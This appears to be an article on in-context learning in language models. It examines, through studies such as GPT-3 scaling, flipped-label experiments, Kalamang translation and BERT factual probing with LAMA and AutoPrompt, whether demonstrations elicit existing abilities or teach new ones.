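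In one of their tasks, each input was a list of 16 random numbers, and its label depended on which side of a hidden boundary it fell, so there were no familiar categories to rename. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family, built for programming, did 19 percentage points better than guessing, and the smaller ones did at most 9 points better. The demonstrations seem unlikely to have pointed to a stored answer. Still, the largest model's accuracy was modest, at about 69% on a two-way choice.

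Instruction tuning seems to have improved the models' use of unrelated labels while making them rely more on the ordinary meanings of familiar ones. It raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy with unrelated labels by 9.6 points, nearly to the level of the 62-billion-parameter base model. But when Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, none of the tuned PaLM models fell clearly below 50% accuracy.

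Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels, because smaller models in their experiments also changed their predictions. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other model families, with and without instruction tuning, and again found that flipped labels affected larger models more. Together, these results suggest that small models have a weaker ability to follow flipped labels rather than none at all.

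Kossen and colleagues also found a limit to how well any of their models learned flipped labels. The models followed the new rule better than guessing, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once there were enough demonstrations. With the neutral labels "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment equally well, more slowly than the normal labels but faster than the flipped ones.

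The elicitation view would predict that the labels' old meanings keep influencing the model's answers. It has more trouble explaining a model that reverses its answers, because that requires counting "sentiment with the labels swapped" as a task the model already had. Rong's experiment with sports and vegetables showed that this is possible, but it stretches the idea of a known task. The acquisition view explains the reversal but has trouble with the lasting influence of the old meanings, because a good learning algorithm should eventually follow any consistent rule, and these models did not fully do so.

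### Hundreds of demonstrations

Kossen and colleagues could use only as many demonstrations as fit in their models' prompts. Later models accept far longer prompts, so researchers can include hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, which is called many-shot prompting. According to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini Pro on tasks beyond classification and found that more demonstrations generally improved performance. They also concluded that many demonstrations could override preferences from pretraining that a few could not.

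If that holds generally, the plateau was partly due to prompt length. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone did badly when the correct answers "Yes" and "No" were swapped, while methods that also changed the weights did much better. The two results come from different models and tasks, so it is still unclear how many contradictory demonstrations a model needs.

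Continued gains from hundreds of demonstrations are hard to explain under the elicitation view, but they do not always mean that the model has learned a general rule. A longer prompt is also more likely to contain a demonstration similar enough to the question for the model to copy its answer. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* therefore separates tasks that mainly reward finding similar examples from those that require the model to use all of them.

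Models also don't weigh all the demonstrations equally. Kossen and colleagues gave models prompts with normal labels in the first half and flipped labels in the second, or the reverse. The predictions leaned towards whichever kind of label came last, even though each prompt contained equal numbers of both.

### Whose message is this?

Kossen and colleagues tested a pairing that no model could have seen in training, using private messages that two of them had exchanged and never made public. The model had to say which of the two had written a given message. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and within the LLaMA-2 family the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

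This contradicts the suggestion that few-shot prompting may fail wherever the model has not already learned the pairing. The models had surely learned something about writing style in general, and perhaps about guessing authorship, but only the demonstrations could connect a particular style to a particular researcher. Proponents of the elicitation view can call this recognising the task of identifying authors, but they would then have to concede that the prompt supplied the information that every answer depended on.

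### A language learned from a grammar book

Translation was among the best examples of selecting an existing ability, because a few French sentences cannot teach a model French. Tanzer and colleagues tested the opposite case with Machine Translation from One Book, in which models translate Kalamang, a recently documented language with virtually no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences paired with English translations. Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could translate Kalamang with this material in the prompt. Google's Gemini team later ran the test on Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once.

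In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested which parts of the book helped with translation. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately. The table shows chrF++ scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation in both letters and words. Lengths are approximate word counts.

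| Material in the prompt | Length | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Book, explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Book, translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Translations into English were as good with only the book's translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of it, as with the whole book. Adding the explanations raised scores for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute this gain to vocabulary, because scores across all their prompts closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. The explanations alone may have helped for the same reason, since they also contain Kalamang words.

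The models therefore learned Kalamang words and phrases from the prompt, but there is little sign that they learned grammar from the explanations. This is less than "learning a language from a book" implies, but a good deal more than selecting an ability they already had, because the vocabulary had to come from the prompt. The rest of the skill, including fluent English and the general practice of translating, came from pretraining.

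A comparison with ordinary training supports this reading. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's sentence pairs and gave Gemini the same pairs in its prompt. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, against Gemini's 26.6, but 28.6 translating into English, against Gemini's 33.1. Gemini may have scored higher into English partly because it already produced better English. Even so, the sentence pairs were comparably useful in a prompt and as training data.

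Nepali gives the opposite result. Gemini had already been trained on the language, and it scored 65.2 translating it into English with only the request in the prompt. Adding five retrieved examples for each word gave 64.9, and adding a whole grammar text gave 64.4. Neither examples nor explanations helped when the model knew the language and the request was clear. Whether examples teach a new ability or select an existing one in translation therefore depends largely on the language.

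The Kalamang scores are limited evidence, because Aycock and colleagues had only 100 test sentences and no fluent speaker to judge the output. They also criticise the Gemini team's earlier comparison of a model with a person, because the person who rated both sets of translations was not fluent and had written one of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so newer ones may make better use of grammatical explanations. Even this model did slightly better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when the researchers added a list of the language's grammatical features to the book's translated examples.

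### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

*CL-bench* extends the test to new knowledge of many kinds. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long contexts that contain, for example, the laws of a fictional country, the manual of an unfamiliar product or data from an experiment. The experts invented the material, altered real facts or chose obscure and very recent ones. When the researchers withheld the context from a model, it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so almost every success depends on information in the prompt.

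The ten models, all from 2025, solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 18.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked lower, with 15.8%.

These scores understate how much the models learned. Each task has 16.6 marking criteria on average, and a model that misses any one of them fails the task. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 25% of such tasks (0.92 to the power of 16.6). Real failures are not independent, but a model can still meet most of the criteria and score low on this benchmark.

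Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overlooked something in the context in 55% of its failures and used something incorrectly in 62%. Many answers did both. About 35% of the failures broke formatting instructions, which has more to do with following directions than with learning. All the models did worse as the input got longer.

Models did worst on the category that asks them to discover patterns in data or work within a simulated environment, averaging about 12%. The researchers think this suggests that models find it harder to infer a rule than to apply a stated one. If so, it matters for few-shot prompting, where the model has to infer the rule from examples. But difficulty in inferring rules cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall average, and did much worse on observational data and simulated environments.

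These results are hard to describe as pure selection, since the laws of an imaginary country cannot already be in the model's weights. Defenders of the elicitation view can still argue that pretraining supplied the ability to read and apply legal texts, and that the prompt supplied only facts. The acquisition view fits the successes, but its defenders must explain why models far stronger than GPT-3 so often missed or misused information in the prompt.

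Part of the shortfall may be a failure of elicitation. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model set itself practice tasks on a context, attempt them and write notes on what it got wrong. They then added the notes to the prompt for the real tasks, leaving the weights unchanged. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8%, and the older GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. The notes came from context the model already had, so the gain came from using the same information better.

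## Whether the growing benefit of examples in larger models shows a new ability

The strongest argument against the elicitation view comes from the GPT-3 study. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained demonstrations. If demonstrations only showed which task to perform, they should have helped small models at least as much as large ones, because a large model should better understand a request without examples. Brown and colleagues were cautious about this in their main text, but they state outright in the chart's caption that larger models learn better from context.

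### Taking the average apart

The study's full results give accuracy scores for 41 tests, one fewer than the published average covers. Fifteen of these are arithmetic problems and word puzzles that the researchers made up, and most of the other 26 are established benchmarks. Subtracting each zero-shot score from the few-shot score and averaging gives these few-shot advantages, in percentage points:

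| Tests | 125M | 350M | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 arithmetic and word puzzles | 0.4 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 24.8 |
| 26 other tests | 2.7 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| All 41 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 14.8 |

The made-up tasks are just over a third of the tests but account for about 69% of the growth. Some of the 125-million-parameter model's scores may be wrong, but measuring growth from the 350-million-parameter model instead gives nearly the same share, 71%.

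Individual tests differ even more:

| Few-shot advantage | 125M | 350M | 760M | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols from a word | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 26.4 | 58.9 |
| Natural Questions | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 3.2 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 18.0 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −13.9 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

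Symbol removal fits the acquisition view best, but even there the advantage from demonstrations grew at every step in model size. Contrary to the average, the full GPT-3 gained less from demonstrations on both TriviaQA and French translation than some much smaller models did. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, zero-shot accuracy rose from 34% to 79% with size, but demonstrations made almost no difference to any model.

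### When the zero-shot score is misleading

The few-shot advantage is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, so a problem with either score can make it grow. On WiC, every model scored zero without demonstrations because of the format or the scoring, and the advantage is 50 to 55 points at every size. This inflates the average advantage but explains almost none of its growth with model size.

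Zero-shot translation scores probably depended on whether each model happened to respond well to the question format, which the researchers used only when there were no demonstrations. From French to English, the scores were 3.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 20.6 at 2.7 billion and 15.1 at 6.7 billion. Knowledge of French is unlikely to jump and then shrink like this as models get larger. With one demonstration, the same three models scored 26.3, 29.0 and 30.5, a much smoother rise.

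Comparing one demonstration with 64 avoids this problem because both prompts use the same format. The extra demonstrations added 9.6 BLEU points at 350 million parameters and between 4.4 and 6.4 at every larger size. On this test, larger models did not make better use of additional demonstrations.

The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompting can also grow because the zero-shot score falls. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the advantage rose from 4.0 points at 13 billion parameters to 17.0 at 175 billion. Almost half of that increase came from a drop in zero-shot accuracy, from 66.2% to 60.5%.

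A ceiling on scores has the opposite effect and can hide growth in the benefit of demonstrations. On two-digit addition, the full GPT-3 scored 76.9% without demonstrations and 100% with them, gaining the maximum possible 23.1 points. The 13-billion-parameter model started at 15.4% and gained 40.1 points. The larger model's smaller gain is therefore not evidence that it used demonstrations less well.

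*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) ran into the same problem with models that take images as well as text. On real images, most models with at least 30 billion parameters already identified colours and shapes with over 95% accuracy, so demonstrations could add little. But some gains were small even where models had room to improve. One 32-billion-parameter model was right 86.9% of the time on a harder set of real images, and 16 demonstrations did not close the remaining gap of about 13 points.

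A ceiling effect does not fully explain why demonstrations helped the full GPT-3 less than the 13-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA. The full model still got 35.7% of the questions wrong without demonstrations. Demonstrations eliminated only about a fifth of those errors, compared with more than a quarter of the smaller model's. The largest model probably needed less help to recognise a trivia question, as the elicitation view would predict.

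### More knowledge to draw out

A larger few-shot advantage may also mean only that the model knows more. Suppose that every model gives the kind of answer the test requires half the time without demonstrations and always with them. A model that knows 2% of the answers would then gain one percentage point from demonstrations, while a model that knows 30% would gain 15. The demonstrations have the same effect on the kind of answer each model gives, but the second model knows more of the answers.

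Natural Questions, the set of factual questions, follows this pattern closely. The few-shot advantage grew from 1.1 to 15.3 points as the models got larger, but the few-shot score stayed between two and three times the zero-shot score at every size. Brown and colleagues suggest that the large gains on this test and WebQuestions may reflect questions or answers written in a style unlike GPT-3's training text. Demonstrations could show the model that style without teaching it any facts.

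This explanation works less well for the analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Without demonstrations, the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters scored almost the same, 52.7% and 53.7%. Twenty demonstrations raised the smaller model's score by 0.8 points and the larger one's by 11.5. If demonstrations only drew out knowledge the models already had, the larger model must have known considerably more about analogies than its zero-shot score suggested. That is possible, but the scores provide no separate evidence for it. The larger model's gain is worth taking seriously but isn't conclusive, because the test has only 374 questions and 11.5 points is 43 of them.

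### Tests that are harder for small models

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot remember all its parts, not because they lack the ability that it is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt small language models more than large ones. They tested 13 base models from five families, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and measured each ability in two ways:

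| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Ask which word comes next, then measure the right word's probability | Measure its probability directly after the passage |
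| Judging grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The word-prediction passages came from LAMBADA, which Brown and colleagues also used. For each ability, Hu and Frank calculated how much better a model did on the less demanding test and called this the demand gap. The gap was significantly larger in smaller models for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for resisting tempting answers. On that test, larger models did not generally do better, because they strongly preferred the tempting answers.

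Hu and Frank found a similar pattern during training. In ten saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the less demanding tests showed both digit-pattern and word-prediction ability earlier than the demanding ones did. The results were weaker for the Pythia family, where the gap between the less demanding and more demanding tests hardly changed with model size on three of the four abilities. Hu and Frank speculate that this was because Pythia models had roughly a tenth as much training text as the others. They tried only one wording for each question about language.

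A prompt full of demonstrations may itself be difficult to process. The model has to keep track of a list of unrelated items, work out where each one ends and recognise that the last one needs an answer. This difficulty could explain why demonstrations made the two smallest GPT-3 models worse at LAMBADA, a task they could partly do on ordinary text. Larger models would have had less trouble with the fill-in-the-blank format and begun to benefit from it. The few-shot advantage would then grow with model size even if small models already had the ability being tested.

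However, demonstrations can also reduce demands by showing what kind of answer to give. In that case they should help small models more than large ones, as they seem to have done in French translation. The theory therefore fits either result unless researchers decide beforehand which prompt is more demanding. Hu and Frank did not test few-shot prompting and list it as future work. Even if they are right, the ability to cope with a long and unusual prompt may improve with size, which is part of the acquisition view.

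### What a larger network can pick up

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* gives a mathematical reason to expect models of different sizes to use the same demonstrations differently. It analyzes a single simplified attention layer that predicts linear functions, as in the experiments on learning from number sequences. The inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a feature of the input, such as how positive a review's wording is. The theory measures a model's size by r, the number of directions it can use.

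The researchers prove that the best small model uses the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. A larger model uses the same directions and adds more. If the model had long prompts in training, its error after M demonstrations is approximately:

```
error = U + (1/M) × [ (r + 1) × S + r × U + r × noise ]
```

S is the part of the answer that depends on directions the model can use, U is the part that depends on directions it cannot use, and "noise" is the amount of random error in the labels. More demonstrations shrink everything in the brackets but not the U outside them.

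Suppose a small model can use two directions and a large model can use ten, the labels contain no noise, and always answering zero gives an error of 1. The table compares a task that depends on only the two main directions with one that depends equally on all ten.

| Task depends on | Demonstrations | Small model's error | Large model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main directions | 16 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
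| | 160 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| All ten directions | 16 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| | 160 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The small model does better on the simple task because the large one also picks up irrelevant variation. On the task that needs all ten directions, the small model barely improves however many demonstrations it gets, while the large one learns the task almost completely. This could help explain why the few-shot advantage grew most on unusual puzzles, if those depend on features of text that small models ignore. It could also help explain why larger models follow flipped labels more readily, since label noise raises the large model's error more.

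The researchers found a similar trade-off in a second theoretical model, in which size is the number of attention heads. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into film-review prompts. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters attended mainly to the original review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both sentences. This agrees with the theory, but the test compared only two models on 100 prompts. The theory covers tiny networks that have learned their training task as well as possible, and the number of directions a layer can use corresponds only loosely to the size of a language model.

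### Later models

Later studies often find that larger models gain more from demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* found that this was generally true within most model families, with exceptions on particular tasks. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) compared prompts that had no demonstrations with prompts that had two. In text classification, larger models made better use of the demonstrations in five of six cases, and the demonstrations made smaller models worse in four of six. In text generation, demonstrations helped one model family but not two others.

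*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) used demonstrations from a different subject than the question, so the model could not copy a similar answer. A 27-billion-parameter model kept improving with more demonstrations, while models with 4 and 12 billion parameters often stalled or got worse, especially on math word problems and law-school logic puzzles. The result for the largest model covers only pairs of subjects where such demonstrations helped. Still, this model was less than a sixth of GPT-3's size, so whatever it had gained did not require 175 billion parameters.

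By contrast, *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that commercial models, which it assumes have stronger prior knowledge, benefited less from demonstrations than openly available models did. Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account would predict this, since a model that already understands the task has less to infer. But commercial and open models also differ in their training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

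### Degree or kind

Whether demonstrations help larger models more depends partly on how one measures the benefit. Small improvements on scores near zero look negligible in percentage points. One can instead compare the odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and doubling those odds gives 1 to 2, or a score of 33%.

On symbol removal, going from one demonstration to 100 added 0.1 points to the smallest GPT-3 model's score, 20.7 to the 13-billion-parameter model's and 21.8 to the largest model's. The odds of a correct answer rose by factors of 3.7, 5.3 and 2.5 respectively. Across all eight models, the factor ranged from 2.5, for the largest, to 5.6. The smallest model's figures are rough, because it solved only three words out of 10,000 with one demonstration and 11 with 100. But there is no sign that the factor increased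 with model size. The larger models were already much better at the puzzle with a single demonstration.

The measure by which a tiny model gained about as much from context as a large one works similarly. It uses the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right token, so equal gains mean that extra context raised that probability by about the same factor. Olsson and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on comparing the 50th and 500th tokens. With some other choices, the small models gained slightly more than the large ones.

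Some of the growth appears on any scale of measurement, because demonstrations lowered the smallest models' accuracy on LAMBADA and raised the largest models'. But the switch from harm to benefit happened well below GPT-3's size. Going from one demonstration to 15, with the format unchanged, lowered the 350-million-parameter model's accuracy by 6.7 points and raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's by 17.0, more than the full GPT-3's gain of 13.9.

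Larger GPT-3 models could therefore do much more with demonstrations, especially on artificial tasks, but most of the evidence suggests a difference of degree. Such a difference can still look like a difference of kind on a particular test. In the theory above, the large model has everything the small one has and a few more directions. On a task that depends only on those extra directions, the small model would learn nothing from any number of demonstrations. The SAT analogies are the most likely example in the GPT-3 results, because only the largest model gained much from demonstrations. But there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the gain was sudden.

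## How much better prompts drew out of BERT-era models

If small models can do more than their scores show, better prompts should raise those scores without any change to the model. Researchers had begun to test this before GPT-3 on BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018. "Masked" means that it learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of them. BERT has two sizes, 110 million and 340 million parameters, so the smaller one is slightly smaller than the smallest GPT-3 model.

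### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used BERT's skill at filling gaps to find out which facts it had picked up from its training text. They gave it sentences such as this one, with a mask token (a symbol that stands for a hidden word) in the blank:

```
Dante was born in ____.
```

BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. If "Florence" comes first, the answer counts as correct.

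The researchers called their test LAMA, short for Language Model Analysis. Most later studies used the largest part of it, which has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database. The facts cover 41 relations, such as place of birth, native language and employer, and every answer is a single token. Petroni and colleagues wrote a single prompt for each relation. The smaller BERT got 31.1% right and the larger one 32.3%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

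Many of the wrong answers were near misses. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome slightly above Florence, the correct answer. The correct answer was among BERT's top ten predictions about 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues also noticed that results varied with the wording of the prompt, so they described their scores as a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model.

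### The search for better prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that lower bound by finding better wordings automatically. One method searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both the subject and object of a known fact, then turned the words linking them into a prompt. Another translated an existing prompt into German and back to get paraphrases. They then chose the best prompt for each relation using a separate set of facts.

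Some gains were large. Replacing "is affiliated with the … religion" with "who converted to …" raised accuracy on religion by 60 percentage points, and changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy on sports positions by 23 points. Across all relations, the best single prompts raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of several prompts raised it to 39.6%.

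The larger BERT gained more, reaching 39.4% with single prompts and 43.9% with the combination. Better single prompts widened the gap between the two sizes from 1.2 points to 5.3. If poor prompts had mainly held back the smaller model, we would expect the gap to narrow.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense. They left five or seven empty positions between the subject and the blank, and had a program choose a "trigger" word for each. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the program used gradients, as developers do in training. But it changed the prompt and left the model's weights alone:

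1. Start with mask tokens in all the trigger positions.
2. Pick one position and run the model on a batch of known facts. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the probability of the right answers would change if each number in that position's embedding changed slightly. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.)
3. Multiply the gradient by the embedding of every word in the vocabulary, and keep a shortlist of the words with the highest results.
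4. Run the model with each word on the shortlist, keep the one that works best, and repeat.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient was (2, −1). A word with the embedding (0.5, 0.1) would score 2×0.5 − 1×0.1 = 0.9, and one with (0.2, 0.6) would score 2×0.2 − 1×0.6 = −0.2, so the first word would look more promising. The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a word is a large one, so the program tests the shortlist on the model itself.

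The resulting prompts were mostly gibberish. For the position an athlete plays, the program chose "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". But the smaller BERT now scored 43.3%.

The method also worked on film reviews. BERT classified 63.2% of them correctly with the plain prompt "this movie was" and 82.3% with trigger words. But neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance on RTE, the test GPT-2 had failed, in which a model must judge whether one sentence implies another. Shin and colleagues pointed out that this does not prove BERT lacked the ability.

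A prompt does not have to consist of words. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, before it does anything else, so a researcher can feed in any list of the right length, including one that matches no word. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) started from the embeddings of Petroni and colleagues' prompts and adjusted them by gradient descent, using 800 known facts for each relation. These "continuous prompts" raised the smaller BERT's score to 48.6%.

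### Facts from a network that knows nothing

BERT's score on the same facts had risen from 31.1% to 48.6% in less than two years, with no change to its weights. Taken at face value, this meant BERT had stored over 50% more facts than the first prompts had shown. But Zhong and colleagues questioned their own result, because some of the answers might have come from the facts used to tune the prompts.

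None of those facts appeared in the test, but the two sets of facts shared patterns. Antarctica was the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and French was the answer to 60% of those about native languages. A simple classifier that used only the words in the name of each fact's subject, with no language model, got 24.6% of the test right. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

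To see whether prompts could exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues tuned them on a network with BERT's design but random weights. The network had no pretraining, so any right answer had to come from the tuning. Continuous prompts still got some answers right, mostly by making the network give the most common answer. AutoPrompt got none right on this network, but it got some right when only the embeddings were random.

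AutoPrompt also exploited the patterns when it was run on the real BERT. Shin and colleagues had barred names and correct answers from the trigger words so that the prompts couldn't give away the answers. But for questions about the position a person held, AutoPrompt still found a prompt, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", that made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the test facts into easy and hard. A fact was easy if the simple classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random embeddings did after fine-tuning on the same known facts. The other 69% were hard. The table gives the smaller BERT's accuracy. Its AutoPrompt score is slightly lower than the one Shin and colleagues reported.

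| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined or paraphrased | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Continuous | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's gain is 11.1 points on the full test but only 2.4 on the hard facts. The gain from continuous prompts falls by about half, from 17.5 points to 8.7. Hard facts make up 69% of the test, so they account for about 6 of those 17.5 points, or roughly a third.

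That third is a reasonable estimate of what the better prompts drew out of BERT, but it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because BERT may have known many of the easy facts, even though a classifier could guess them. The tuned prompts also pushed BERT towards common answers, which were usually wrong for the hard facts. For example, both AutoPrompt and continuous prompts led it to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. The estimate could be too high because some hard facts may follow patterns that the three control models missed.

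Jiang and colleagues' gains shrink by a similar amount under a stricter measure. They also calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that always answering "French" would earn very little. On this measure, their best combination of prompts raised the smaller BERT's score from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half the gain on the ordinary measure. These prompts were at least mostly readable English. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, suggests that paraphrases may work better when they are closer to the wording of the training text. If so, they would be drawing out knowledge the model already had. The survey describes the question as unresolved for optimised prompts in general.

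### The right kind of answer

The scores from hand-written prompts may have overstated BERT's knowledge too. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin et al., 2021) introduced a new test with the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation was correct equally often. With hand-written prompts, the larger BERT scored 16.5% on this test, compared with 30.4% on LAMA. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 52% of its responses on average, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions.

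The researchers also hid the subject, leaving only "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, BERT's answers to this prompt correlated strongly with its answers when the subject was named. They concluded that BERT was mostly guessing from the prompt's wording, with some influence from the subject's name.

On questions about where a person had worked, BERT scored 11.0% with the prompt "used to work in" and 40.3% with "was born in", a prompt mined by Jiang and colleagues. The second prompt has the wrong meaning, but it led BERT to give answers that were common in the test.

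Cao and colleagues go too far, though, in attributing the earlier results mainly to prompts that happened to fit the test. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 1.7% on the balanced test, so BERT's 16.5% reflects much more than a fixed guess. Some of the drop may also have come from obscure answers that rarely appeared in BERT's training data. BERT can get some answers from names alone, for example by predicting that people with Italian names come from Rome. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists such guesses among the explanations researchers have proposed for LAMA scores.

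In the same study, adding ten examples to the prompt, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", raised the larger BERT model's score on LAMA from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples could not have taught BERT the facts it was tested on, because none of them contained the right answer and one person's birthplace gives no information about another's.

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the right type of answer. For questions about citizenship, BERT named a country far more often once it had examples to follow. But among answers of the right type, the correct one rose in BERT's ranking for 33% of questions, fell for 31% and did not move for the rest. The examples thus helped BERT, a masked model with 340 million parameters, mainly through task recognition. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) also put examples in BERT's prompts and noted how closely this resembled GPT-3's in-context learning.

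### Making a masked model write

In all these tests, the model had to produce only one word at a time. Brown and colleagues' few-shot tasks often required whole sentences, which masked models seemed unable to produce. Researchers who wanted few-shot results from masked models usually changed the weights, as in pattern-exploiting training, which fine-tunes a model on fill-in-the-blank prompts.

Patel, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, avoided the extra training. They used mT5, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters trained to fill in missing stretches of text. When they gave it two demonstrations and left a blank for the translation, it often translated only the beginning of the sentence. So they kept only the first word of its answer, added that word to the prompt and ran the model again, repeating this until the translation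 was complete. This raised the English-to-Russian score from 1.9 to 20.1 on a version of BLEU.

mT5 averaged 12.3 over 182 language pairs with two demonstrations. XGLM, a multilingual model that works like GPT-3, averaged 12.2 with 32 demonstrations and twice as many parameters. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differed in their training data and design, so the comparison does not show that reading in both directions explains mT5's result. But the jump from 1.9 to 20.1 came from one model with the same weights and number of demonstrations.

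### What DeBERTa could do all along

The clearest example of an ability being discovered late is in DeBERTa, Microsoft's improved version of BERT. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) showed that the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could do few-shot tasks without further training. Samuel dates DeBERTa's release to one month after GPT-3's, although the largest version may have come out some months later. Either way, the ability went unnoticed for more than three years. As late as 2023, a paper that Samuel quotes strongly advised against BERT-style models, partly because they were so limited at generating text.

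His method puts three mask tokens after the prompt, followed by the marker that DeBERTa expects at the end of a text. DeBERTa fills in the first mask, and he adds that token to the prompt, puts three new masks after it and repeats. Without the two extra masks, the end marker would come straight after the blank, and DeBERTa would tend to finish the sentence, for example with a full stop. Three masks suit the model because the longest gaps in its training were three tokens long.

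For multiple-choice questions, he hides each token of a possible answer in turn, measures the probability DeBERTa gives it, and combines the results. Extra masks help here too. Without them, the model can predict a piece of a long word from the pieces after it, so it rates "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" as far more probable than "super".

The table compares DeBERTa with the GPT-3 model closest to it in size. "Several" means between 4 and 64 demonstrations, depending on the task.

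| Test | Model | No demonstrations | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | DeBERTa 1.5B | 65.4 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| | GPT-3 1.3B | 55.9 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| Winograd schemas | DeBERTa 1.5B | 74.0 | 80.7 | 85.6 |
| | GPT-3 1.3B | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| TriviaQA | DeBERTa 1.5B | 6.9 | 14.3 | 17.9 |
| | GPT-3 1.3B | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
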